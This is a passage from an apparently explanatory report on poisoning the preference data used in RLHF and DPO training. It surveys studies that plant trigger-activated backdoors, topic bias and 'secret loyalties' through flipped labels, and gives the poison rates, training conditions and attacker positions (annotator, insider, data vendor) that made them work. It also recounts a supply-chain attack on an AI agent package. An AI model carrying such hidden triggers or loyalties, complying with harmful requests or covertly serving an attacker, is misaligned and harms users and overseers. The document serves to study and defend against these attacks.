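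Attackers have tampered with real AI software, although for a different purpose. The Romanian news report *Un program oficial Microsoft a fost compromis de hackeri* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents with almost 200,000 downloads a month. On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions as official updates on PyPI, a public repository for Python software. PyPI's administrators isolated the first after about 31 minutes. The second appeared two minutes later and stayed up for about eight minutes. Developers may have installed the two versions around 150 times in total, an estimate based on normal download rates.

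The malicious program looked for passwords and access keys, including keys for Hugging Face, a site where many developers store datasets and checkpoints. A thief with such a key might be able to replace a dataset, but this incident was an attempt to steal credentials, not a case of poisoning. It shows that attackers can reach developers through an official update, and a tampered feedback-training package might arrive the same way.

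### Employees and undisclosed attacks

An employee's access depends on the job. An engineer on the training team may be able to edit the preference data, the reward model's weights, the judge's instructions or the code that calculates the reward. The change can be as small as the reversed sign in Ziegler and colleagues' code. With AI feedback, an insider who controls the judge can reward a chosen behaviour without altering any stored label.

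Employees may also know things that outsiders have to guess, such as which tests the model must pass and which data the company inspects. Code review, limited permissions and access logs make it harder for one person to act alone. These controls are less effective if the person who makes a change can also approve it or delete the record of it. An outsider who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's permissions, and the outsider's actions may be logged under the employee's name.

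Banerjee, writing for a newsletter on AI compute policy, lists three kinds of behaviour an attacker might embed in a model: systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or organisation. An insider seems better placed than an annotator to create one, because the behaviour would have to persist across many situations and survive the company's own tests.

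It is difficult to know how often anyone tampers with feedback outside experiments. Hillel and colleagues attacked small open models, as did Entezami and Naseh, and neither paper documents anyone poisoning a deployed model's preference data. Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use Lazarus, but that statement covers only one technique, which doesn't involve preference data.

Banerjee points out that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicise it and that attackers have no reason to. The most successful operations may therefore remain secret. Victims might not even know that their preference data has been tampered with, because the record may not show that anyone changed a label.

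## Planting a backdoor through human preference labels

Honest annotators disagree about many pairs, and *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, calls flipped preferences ubiquitous in human feedback. A few hundred false labels among tens of thousands make little difference if they are scattered at random. But if the falsely labelled prompts all share a feature that the reward model can recognise, the model can learn a different preference for prompts with that feature.

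### Why a small share can be enough

Suppose honest annotators would all make the same choice between two answers, and an attacker flips a share $q$ of these identical comparisons. The earlier loss for a soft label then applies, with $1-q$ in place of the AI judge's probability. If $\Delta$ is the score of the answer that honest annotators prefer minus the score of the other, the loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=1-q$, which means a gap of

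$$\Delta=\log\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If the attacker flips 0.5% of the labels, the best-fitting gap is 5.3 points in favour of the honest choice, and at 5% it is still 2.9. The gap reaches zero when the attacker flips half of the labels, and it reverses only when the attacker flips more than half.

The effect is just as small when honest annotators disagree. In the earlier two-answer example, 80% of annotators preferred the refusal and the trained policy refused 96.0% of the time. Flipping 0.5% of the labels at random lowers the share of labels favouring the refusal to 79.7% and the refusal rate to 95.9%. *Provably Robust DPO* gives a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one, for a version of DPO that corrects for random flips. The bound is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of flipped labels, so flipping 0.5% of them raises it by about 1%.

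Now suppose the attacker makes the same number of flips, but only on prompts containing a trigger that no honest annotator uses. The attacker has flipped every label in this small group, so only 20% favour the refusal, and the gap changes from +1.39 to −1.39. After training, the policy refuses 96% of the time without the trigger and 9% of the time with it. The calculation depends on the attacker's share of the triggered prompts, which is 100%, and not on their share of the whole dataset.

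The calculation assumes that the reward model can fit the two groups separately. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and it has only a limited number of examples from which to learn that the trigger reverses the order of the answers. Giving every answer after the trigger the same bonus would not be enough, because the loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for two answers to the same prompt. The number of examples needed has to be found by experiment.

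### A trigger for any harmful request

Earlier backdoors in language models mostly had narrow aims, such as producing negative text about a particular company or person. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request. Their attacker is an annotator in a project like Bai and colleagues'. The annotator writes harmful requests, adds the secret trigger to each and marks the more harmful of the two answers as better.

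Running a real annotation project would have cost too much, so the researchers altered Anthropic's published harmlessness data, which has about 42,500 pairs. In a random subset, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They fine-tuned two sizes of LLaMA-2, an open language model from Meta, on the chosen answers and then trained reward models from the fine-tuned models. They tested each reward model on about 2,200 pairs, once with normal prompts and once with the trigger added to every prompt. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the less harmful answer got the higher score.

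| Poison rate in the harmlessness data | 7B model, normal prompts | 7B model, with trigger | 13B model, normal prompts | 13B model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

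Poisoning 0.5% of the preference pairs, or 212 pairs, was enough to make the smaller reward model score the more harmful answer higher in most test pairs that contained the trigger. If the trigger completely reversed the model's preferences, accuracy would fall from its normal 74% to about 26%, and a poison rate of 5% came close to that. Accuracy on normal prompts barely changed, so a developer who tested only those would have seen nothing wrong. The larger model was no more resistant to the attack.

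Six other triggers, including one that was a single token, worked about as well on the reward model. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations, or only those about murder, had no consistent advantage over poisoning randomly chosen ones. Rando and Tramèr released the poisoned models for further research, and their group later held a competition to find the backdoors in such models, according to SPY Lab's *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, a blog summary of the paper.

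To test whether the backdoor would carry over to a policy, the researchers used PPO to train 7B and 13B policies against the poisoned 7B reward models. They gave each policy 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, then used a clean reward model to score the answers for harmlessness. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring so that it could not directly affect the scores.

The backdoor appeared in both sizes of policy at a poison rate of 5%, or about 2,130 pairs, and was stronger at 10%. The 5% rate is ten times the amount that had been enough to mislead the reward model. In one published example, a user asks whether it would be best to run over a person who won't move from in front of the car. With the trigger in the prompt, the 13B policy trained at 4% poison asked the user to repeat the question, while the one trained at 5% said yes. The main results are distributions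 of harmlessness scores, so they do not show exactly how often the policies complied.

A poison rate of 3% was enough in two variations. In one, the attacker targeted only requests about murder, and the backdoor worked well on that subject but spread little to others. In the other, the researchers ran PPO over the prompts twice. This exposed the policy to more triggered prompts than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts.

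They also trained 7B models on the poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone. Even at poison rates of 5% and 10%, the backdoor did not work on new requests. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the backdoor more general, although planting it took far more poisoned data than misleading the reward model did.

### Why the second step is harder

During PPO, the reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only after the policy has produced one, and a policy just fine-tuned on harmless answers rarely does.

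The size of the reward gap therefore matters, as well as its direction. Suppose the policy complies with triggered requests 1% of the time before PPO, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Under the exact solution given earlier, a gap of 0.5 points in favour of complying would raise that rate to only 2.7%, while a gap of 3 points would raise it to 80%. A reward model can rank the harmful answer higher almost every time and still have little effect on the policy if the gap is small. Rando and Tramèr found that their reward models scored harmful answers higher by larger margins as the poison rate rose, which helps explain why the attack succeeded at higher rates.

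The policy also has to encounter the trigger often enough. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, fewer than half of all batches of 128 prompts would contain a triggered prompt. At 5%, an average batch would contain about six. The policy is rewarded for harmless answers on all the other prompts, so it will tend to answer triggered prompts the same way until it has learned to treat them differently.

Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF may tolerate poisoned labels because it already has to cope with a lot of disagreement between annotators. This doesn't fit their results very well, since the reward model is the part that learns from the disputed labels, and 212 pairs were enough to mislead it. As the calculation above showed, tolerance of random errors gives little protection against errors that all share a trigger.

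These difficulties belong to training with a separate reward model, so the 5% figure need not apply to DPO.

### Could a real annotator do this?

The trigger can reach the PPO stage only because the simulated developer reuses the reward model's training prompts there. Rando and Tramèr took this practice from Bai and colleagues, but other developers do it differently. InstructGPT's PPO prompts all came from OpenAI's customers, so an annotator could not have added a trigger to them. The reward model might still have contained the backdoor, but the policy would have had no triggered prompts to learn from. The attacker would also have needed to submit prompts as a customer, or to choose a trigger common enough to appear in customers' prompts by chance, and ordinary users would soon discover a trigger that common.

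Rando and Tramèr also assume that nobody checks for hostile labels. They point out that having one person write the prompt and another compare the answers would make the process more robust. Searching the data for harmful prompts would not help much, because a harmlessness dataset is supposed to contain them.

*WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, reports stricter checks. Contractors first completed a paid trial of a few hours, and researchers checked the results by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 of the comparison tasks, gave the same tasks to every labeller, and found that their answers agreed with the labellers' 74% of the time. These checks would catch a careless labeller, but not one who mislabels only triggered prompts, because the shared tasks would not contain the trigger.

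Rando and Tramèr call the 5% of data needed to poison a policy "likely impractical", but that depends on how the developer divides the work. The five most productive *WebGPT* contractors provided around half of the data, or about 10% each on average, so one person could have supplied 5%. An average top contractor would have had to poison half of their work, though, and a reviewer reading a sample of it would probably notice the same odd text at the end of many prompts. A group of annotators could each poison a smaller share of their work.

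Another limitation is that the answers in the preference data came from Anthropic's models, not from the LLaMA-2 models under attack. A malicious annotator in a real project could seek out requests that the current model answers badly, which might reduce the amount of poisoned data needed. But a developer who keeps collecting labels on new answers might accidentally correct a partly formed backdoor. Rando and Tramèr say only that their attack might behave differently in a project that collects labels this way.

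The trained policies were also poor assistants. Even the unpoisoned ones answered some requests with only "Sorry, what?". At a 10% poisoning rate, policies of both sizes replied with only an ellipsis to several published prompts that didn't contain the trigger. Such replies are harmless, so the policies could keep their average scores on normal prompts, but a developer would still have noticed that something was wrong.

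### Longer answers, favoured subjects and a chosen answer

People other than annotators can also poison preference data, and attackers can have aims other than producing harmful answers. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) describes earlier attacks that flip labels, plant triggers or add new pairs. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped labels to make a model's answers longer, using a method they call RankPoison. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added pairs to make a model praise or criticise a chosen subject. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels to promote or demote one particular answer.

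*GREAT* (2025), a later paper on backdoors with more natural triggers, sums up attacks of this kind as needing as little as 1–5% poisoned data. The range is hard to interpret on its own because the attackers had different powers and the researchers measured success in different ways.

| Experiment | What the attacker can do | Aim | Poison rate in the preference data | Result in the trained policy |
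|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Write triggered prompts and label them | Harmful answers to any triggered request | 5% | Backdoor appears in both sizes |
| Wang and colleagues | Flip labels | Longer answers | 5% | Longer than a clean model's answer on 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Add pairs with new answers | Praise or criticism of a subject | 1% or 4.6% | Success in 18 of 24 cases |
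| Wu and colleagues | Flip labels | One chosen answer | 1% | Policy gives the chosen answer 93% of the time |

Longer answers can cost users and providers money, because companies often charge for their models by the token. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who could see the entire dataset and pick which 5% of labels to flip. That assumption fits a labelling company or a dataset publisher better than a single annotator. The attack lengthened a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer from 63 to 86 tokens, or to 74 when the attacker chose at random among suitable pairs.

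Choosing the pairs carefully also made the attack harder to notice. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% when the pairs were chosen at random. But at a poison rate of 1%, careful selection no longer had a clear advantage.

The attack changed the reward model surprisingly little. The clean version scored the longer of two answers higher in 42% of test pairs, and the poisoned version did so in 50%. The attack removed a tendency to favour short answers but did not create a strong preference for long ones. In another experiment, the researchers flipped 5% of labels in favour of answers with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. The flipped-label formula may explain the difference. Almost every pair differs in length, so many honest labels counteract the flipped ones. But probably far fewer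 pairs differ in exclamation marks, so the attacker's labels could be the majority among those pairs.

The same reasoning may explain why a common trigger was less selective. When Wang and colleagues used an ordinary question word as the trigger, the poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean model on 70% of prompts with the word, but also on 54% of prompts without it. Many honest pairs already contained the word, so the poisoned pairs were not the only examples from which the model learned how to respond to it. The share of harmful answers to prompts without the trigger also rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, which a developer might have noticed.

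Baumgärtner and colleagues studied an attacker who had more control over the content but used no trigger. The attacker added pairs whose preferred answers mentioned one of six subjects, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, in a positive or negative tone. An AI model wrote these answers to resemble the originals. In one dataset, the 3,500 added pairs made up 1% of the preference data. The same attack also added 2,000 answers to the supervised fine-tuning data, or 5.1% of that data.

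The researchers trained their policy, an 11-billion-parameter model, with repeated best-of-n sampling instead of PPO. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the selected answers. They counted an attack as successful if the intended mentions increased over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of answers at the end. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 cases where the aim was praise, the model praised the subject in at least 95% of its answers. These attacks were very effective but also obvious, because the praise appeared even when the question had nothing to do with the subject.

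The attack succeeded every time the fine-tuned model, before any reinforcement learning, already mentioned the subject in the intended tone in more than 5.3% of its answers. If each answer has a 5.3% chance of containing such a mention, a set of 32 answers has an 82% chance of including at least one. If the chance per answer is 0.1%, that falls to 3%, and the reward model usually has no such answer to select. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a subject that the clean policy already mentions often enough. This supports the explanation that Rando and Tramèr's backdoor was hard to transfer from the reward model to the policy because the policy rarely wrote harmful answers by itself.

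Wu and colleagues report the lowest poison rate. Flipping about 90 labels in a dataset of 30,000 pairs (0.3%) made a reward model rank even its least favoured answer above the alternatives with a 100% success rate. After reinforcement learning, the policy gave a randomly chosen target answer 93% of the time at a poison rate of 1% and 99% of the time at 5%, compared with less than 1% without poison. Three existing methods for cleaning data or limiting the effect of bad labels did not noticeably weaken the attack on the language model's reward model, even at a poison rate of 0.3%.

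These figures probably make preference training look more fragile than it usually is. The dataset contains many identical answers, so 90 flips could cover much of the evidence about one answer and others like it. The researchers also ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost, while they repeated the other experiments five times. The same kind of attack did much worse in two of three simulated robot tasks, where the best attempt to promote a bad outcome succeeded only slightly more than half the time, even with 10% of the labels flipped.

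## How much poison is needed under DPO and across several training stages

Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the data to pass their backdoor on to a policy trained with PPO, probably because the policy rarely wrote harmful answers that PPO could reinforce. DPO removes this difficulty for the attacker because it trains the policy directly on preference pairs, and the attacker's pairs already contain a harmful answer marked as the better one.

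Suppose a policy complies with 1% of triggered requests, and the data contain 212 poisoned pairs. In one pass over these prompts, with one answer sampled per prompt, PPO would get about two harmful answers to reinforce. DPO would train on all 212, raising the probability of each harmful answer relative to the refusal paired with it. In theory both methods lead to the same optimal policy, but a real training run can stop long before reaching it.

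However, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so a model can learn to rank a harmful answer higher and still rarely write one. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained using DPO with 10% poisoned pairs ranked the attacker's answer higher in 98.7% and 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3% before training, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote in response to new prompts. The paper suggests the relative loss as a possible reason. The models may also have partly memorised the training pairs.

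### Random pairs and chosen pairs

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested Rando and Tramèr's kind of backdoor on DPO, using the same 42,500 harmlessness pairs to train Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters each. It reports that DPO can be backdoored by poisoning only 0.5% of the data, compared with at least 4% for PPO. The PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr's experiments, and the 0.5% figure applies only if the attacker carefully chooses which pairs to poison.

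The table gives the results for Llama 2 after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poison rate in the preference data | Poisoned pairs | Rating with random pairs | Rating with chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | About 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | About 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | About 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
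| 5% | About 2,130 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

With random pairs, the rating rose clearly only at 4%, which is close to the rate Rando and Tramèr needed for PPO. These results alone therefore don't show that DPO is easier to poison with random pairs. About 212 chosen pairs led to a higher rating than 2,130 random ones. But when a clean reward model scored the answers, the random pairs had the larger effect. The trigger lowered an answer's score by 4.26 points with the 2,130 random pairs and by 2.46 with the 212 chosen ones. The number of training passes also mattered, since after only two passes the 212 chosen pairs had hardly more effect than 212 random ones.

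Pathmanathan and colleagues note that choosing pairs by their difference in reward had not helped against PPO. They suspect that PPO's two levels of learning make it harder to attack efficiently.

To choose the pairs, the attacker first has to train a model on the clean data and find which pairs influence it most. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most influential pairs, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. The attacker therefore needs the dataset and some knowledge of the developer's model, which a dataset publisher or labelling company is more likely to have than a single annotator. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poison. Flipping a carefully chosen 25% of the labels had the same effect as flipping 50% at random, and Pathmanathan and colleagues call even 25% impractical.

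### Two attacks on 22 models

The three models in that study are too few to show how much vulnerability varies. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to compare 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in eight scenarios, four for each of two attacks. Content injection poisons 3% of the preference data that Bai and colleagues released, to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the prompt contains a trigger. Alignment deterioration poisons 5% of the public UltraFeedback dataset, and makes answers to such prompts less helpful, less truthful, less honest or worse at following instructions.

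At the same poison rate, the first attack raised the frequency of the chosen mention by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the least affected model and 82 points in the most affected one. Most models behaved almost normally without the trigger.

The next table compares the smallest and largest models in each family. The deterioration figures are points lost on a reward model's scale, where an unpoisoned model scores roughly 60 to 70.

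| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Increase in mentions | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 and 32 | 8 and 54 | 16 and 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 and 14 | 37 and 82 | 24 and 29 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 | 10 and 15 | 13 and 17 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 and 9 | 11 and 9 | 20 and 25 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 and 9 | 2 and 1 | 24 and 27 |
| Llama-2 | 7 and 13 | 67 and 12 | 20 and 24 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that model size has a mixed effect. This is true of content injection, but in the second attack the larger model deteriorated more in all six model families. This may be partly because larger models perform better to begin with, so their scores can drop further. The type of damage mattered more than model size. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty never fell by more than 12.

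The researchers also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a line to the logarithm of the frequency of mentions. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the result was

$$\log f=143.37\,r-7.41,$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ is the poison rate. The line gives a frequency of 0.3% at a poison rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Fu and colleagues take this kind of relationship as a sign that even a little poison can change behaviour dramatically. In this example, though, almost nothing happens below 1%, and after that each further percentage point multiplies the frequency by about four. The line can't continue much beyond 5%, because the frequency would exceed 100%.

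The effect also depended on the trigger. Across eight triggers at the same poison rate, the increase in Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla ranged from 5 to 97 points. Triggers that did not fit the surrounding text tended to work better.

In another test, every prompt stated a year, and the researchers poisoned only those with 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for 2022 and 2023 and about 27 for the poisoned years. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), although neither year had appeared in training. An attacker may therefore not need to include every trigger in the poisoned data.

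### What the theory adds

Experiments can show that a certain amount of poison was enough, but not that an attacker couldn't have managed with less. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* therefore treats the attack as a minimisation problem. The attacker looks for the smallest set of extra pairs $D$ that brings the trained policy close to a target:

$$\min_D |D|\quad\text{such that}\quad \|\pi^\dagger-\pi_D\|_1\le\epsilon.$$

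Here $\pi^\dagger$ is the attacker's target policy, $\pi_D$ is the policy trained on the clean and added pairs, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed difference in answer probabilities. The paper's bounds suggest that when the target is far from the reference model, poisoned DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than poisoned RLHF does, so DPO may be harder to poison for some aims. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows everything about the training and can write a pair with any desired features, which is more than a real attacker could usually do.

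Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, studied an attacker who can only flip labels. In the simplest version of their model, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. Different sets of flips can then produce exactly the same reward model, and the attacker wants the cheapest set:

$$\min_\zeta \|\zeta\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi\zeta_0.$$

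The vector $\zeta_0$ describes how an existing attack changes the probability of each label, and $\zeta$ is a replacement that needs fewer label flips and keeps every probability between 0 and 1. Each column of the matrix $\Phi$ contains the difference in features between the two answers in a pair. Suppose the difference in a third pair equals the sum of the differences in the first two, and the label favours the first answer in all three. Flipping the third label then has the same effect on the reward model as flipping the other two, but takes one flip instead of two.

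Such substitutes are more common when there are many more pairs than features. The researchers tested this on Wang and colleagues' attack, which flipped 5% of the labels to make answers longer. Their method reduced the number of flips by 8–13% in a dataset of 74,000 pairs and by 20–30% in one of 161,000. It didn't reduce the number in a dataset of 3,820 pairs, where the models had more features than there were training pairs. Using fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. In one model trained on the largest dataset, the original attack lengthened answers by 55% on average, but the version with 30% fewer flips lengthened them by only 27%.

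A lower limit would be more useful to a defender, because an attacker with fewer flips could not succeed. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove one for a simplified form of DPO with fixed features:

$$|F|\ge\frac{\|g\|_2}{2\beta}.$$

$F$ is the set of flipped pairs. The vector $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target policy, and its length measures how strongly the clean data push the policy away from that target. One flip can cancel at most $2\beta$ of this push, so if $\beta$ is 0.1 and the push is 50, the attacker needs at least 250 flips. Even a larger number may fail, because flipping the available pairs might not push the policy in the right direction.

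Pathmanathan and colleagues found that models trained with a smaller $\beta$ were more vulnerable, although the formula seems to imply that a smaller $\beta$ protects the model. The two results are compatible because the push from honest data also depends on $\beta$, so reducing it weakens the push from both honest and poisoned data. Pathmanathan and colleagues also measured how harmful the answers became, rather than whether the policy reached an exact target.

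If a developer doubles the number of honest pairs that oppose the target, their push against it roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues similarly describe the earlier analysis of added pairs as showing that the poison must grow in proportion to the original dataset. A trigger might avoid much of this push, because honest pairs without the trigger provide little information about how to answer prompts that contain it.

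### Poison in two training stages

An attacker may be able to reach the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data as well as the preference data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B). The SFT data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. The attacker added a trigger to some of those requests and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. In the preference data, which was the same harmlessness data Rando and Tramèr used, the attacker added the trigger to randomly chosen prompts and flipped the labels.

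The SFT poison rate in this paper is a percentage of the 4,500 refusals, so a rate of 2% means 90 examples, or 0.37% of all the fine-tuning data. Those 90 examples were enough to make a model comply with over 90% of triggered harmful requests immediately after fine-tuning. Clean DPO or clean PPO then reduced compliance with these requests to almost zero.

The next table shows the results for the smallest Qwen model after DPO. The numbers of flipped pairs apply only if the researchers used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs.

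| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Flipped pairs in DPO | Total poisoned examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | None | 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (638) | 638 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% (851) | 851 | 100% |
| 0.5% (23) | 1% (425) | 448 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (213) | 303 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat 0.5% in SFT plus 1% in DPO as the same budget as 1.5% in DPO alone, but the split attack used 30% fewer poisoned examples because the SFT dataset is much smaller. Replacing 213 flipped pairs with 23 poisoned SFT examples raised the success rate from 92.8% to 100%. The paper also describes 2% in SFT plus 0.5% in DPO as a larger budget than 0.5% plus 1%, although it contains only 303 poisoned examples, compared with 448. The attacker who poisoned only SFT never had more than 180 examples, so the table doesn't show whether the effect of several hundred would have survived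 DPO on clean data.

With PPO, neither kind of poison worked well alone. Flipping 5% of the preference pairs, about 2,130, had almost no effect when the fine-tuning data were clean. When the attacker also poisoned 2% of the refusals, the attack worked on the three larger models. It failed on the smallest Qwen model even with 10% of the pairs flipped. The poisoned fine-tuning examples had taught the policy to write harmful answers after the trigger, so PPO had harmful answers to reinforce. This supports the explanation of why Rando and Tramèr found it hard to pass a backdoor from the reward model to the policy.

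These experiments are also better evidence than those of Pathmanathan and colleagues that DPO is easier to poison than PPO. Both attacks used randomly chosen pairs from the same dataset, yet the attack on DPO almost completely succeeded with 1.5% of the pairs poisoned, while the attack on PPO almost failed with 5%. The comparison is still imperfect, because the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO, so the penalty kept the PPO policy closer to its starting point. They also trained all of the policy's parameters with DPO but only a small set of added parameters with PPO.

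Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it, but another of their experiments casts some doubt on this. They planted a backdoor during SFT, trained the model with clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% of the preference pairs flipped. The poisoned PPO stage did not bring the backdoor back, although a backdoor planted during DPO did survive into the same PPO stage. So poison in a later stage may be able to preserve a backdoor that is still active but not revive one that clean DPO has suppressed.

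However, clean DPO doesn't suppress every earlier backdoor. Zhang planted backdoors during pretraining, and in one test on the largest models, the attack success rate was 16.2% after clean SFT and 16.4% after clean DPO. These are averages of three runs, which ranged from about 3% to 26%. The content of the preference data may explain the difference from Sanderson and colleagues' experiment. Their harmlessness pairs directly opposed the backdoor by rewarding safe answers to harmful requests. Preference data for an agent that runs commands may contain nothing that opposes a particular hidden command.

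Two attackers who poison different stages gain much less from each other's work if they use different triggers. In a test on Llama-3 8B with 1% poison in each stage, the DPO trigger reduced the average score given by a clean reward model from 1.14 to −5.23, while the SFT trigger reduced it only to 0.44. Putting both triggers in one prompt had about the same effect as the DPO trigger alone. The strong combined attack needs the same trigger in both datasets, which a company that supplies both could arrange most easily.

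### Rando and Tramèr's 5% again

Rando and Tramèr's attack worked with PPO at a 5% poison rate, but the same rate barely worked in Sanderson and colleagues' attack on the reward model. One likely reason is that Rando and Tramèr also fine-tuned their models on the preferred answers from the poisoned data, so their attack affected both fine-tuning and the reward model. However, they said that clean fine-tuning data would also work.

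That claim now looks doubtful for a model that has learned from thousands of explicit refusals, as Sanderson and colleagues' models had. It could still be true of Rando and Tramèr's models, which were fine-tuned on ordinary harmlessness conversations. A model trained on clean versions of these might have complied with harmful requests often enough for PPO to reinforce compliance. Differences in measurement are less likely to explain the disagreement, because Sanderson and colleagues also compared harmlessness scores, as Rando and Tramèr did, and on Llama-3 8B the trigger changed those scores only when both datasets contained poison.

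Repeating Rando and Tramèr's experiment with clean fine-tuning data and 5% poison in the preference data would show whether poisoning the preference data alone is enough. Without that test, the 5% figure is best read as the amount needed by an attacker who can influence both stages.

### A share or a number?

Researchers usually report poison as a percentage of the dataset, but an attacker has to produce a certain number of examples. If a backdoor needs 1% of the preference data, the attacker must supply 425 pairs in a dataset of 42,500 and 10,000 in a dataset of a million. If it needs 425 pairs whatever the size of the dataset, enlarging the dataset doesn't make the attack harder.

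The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger. With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. No attack with 100 documents succeeded in these experiments.

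The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding more harmless instructions barely changed the attack's success rate. But they always included as many clean refusals, which directly oppose the attack, as poisoned examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether including more clean refusals than poisoned examples would have weakened the attack.

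The required number also varies between attacks. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B that planted hidden tool calls, which are requests an AI agent sends to other software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The clean data varied only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so the experiment covered a much narrower range of dataset sizes than the pretraining study. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), fine-tuning with the same number of poisoned examples produced success rates between 3% and 80%, depending on which examples the researchers used.

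Souly and colleagues did not study preference training, and the preference experiments don't show whether the share or the number of poisoned pairs matters, because they raised both together. Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues all used the same harmlessness dataset, so 5% was about 2,130 pairs in each study. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned pairs fixed and add many more clean ones.

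The attack's success could depend mainly on the number of poisoned pairs or on their share of the data. In the earlier Bradley-Terry calculation, only the attacker's share of the triggered prompts mattered, and adding honest pairs without the trigger leaves that share at 100%. This suggests that the number matters more, especially for DPO, where every pass through the data includes every poisoned pair. With PPO, the share could matter more, because the policy also learns from all the prompts where it is rewarded for harmless answers. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, two passes at 3% poison worked less well than one pass at 5%, which fits this explanation. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, so it is not equivalent to adding new poisoned pairs.

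The number of poisoned pairs an attack needs affects who could carry it out on a large project. An InstructGPT contractor who did an equal share of the work, about 825 prompts, could have supplied 425 poisoned pairs but not 10,000.

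## Manipulating the AI judge that gives the reward

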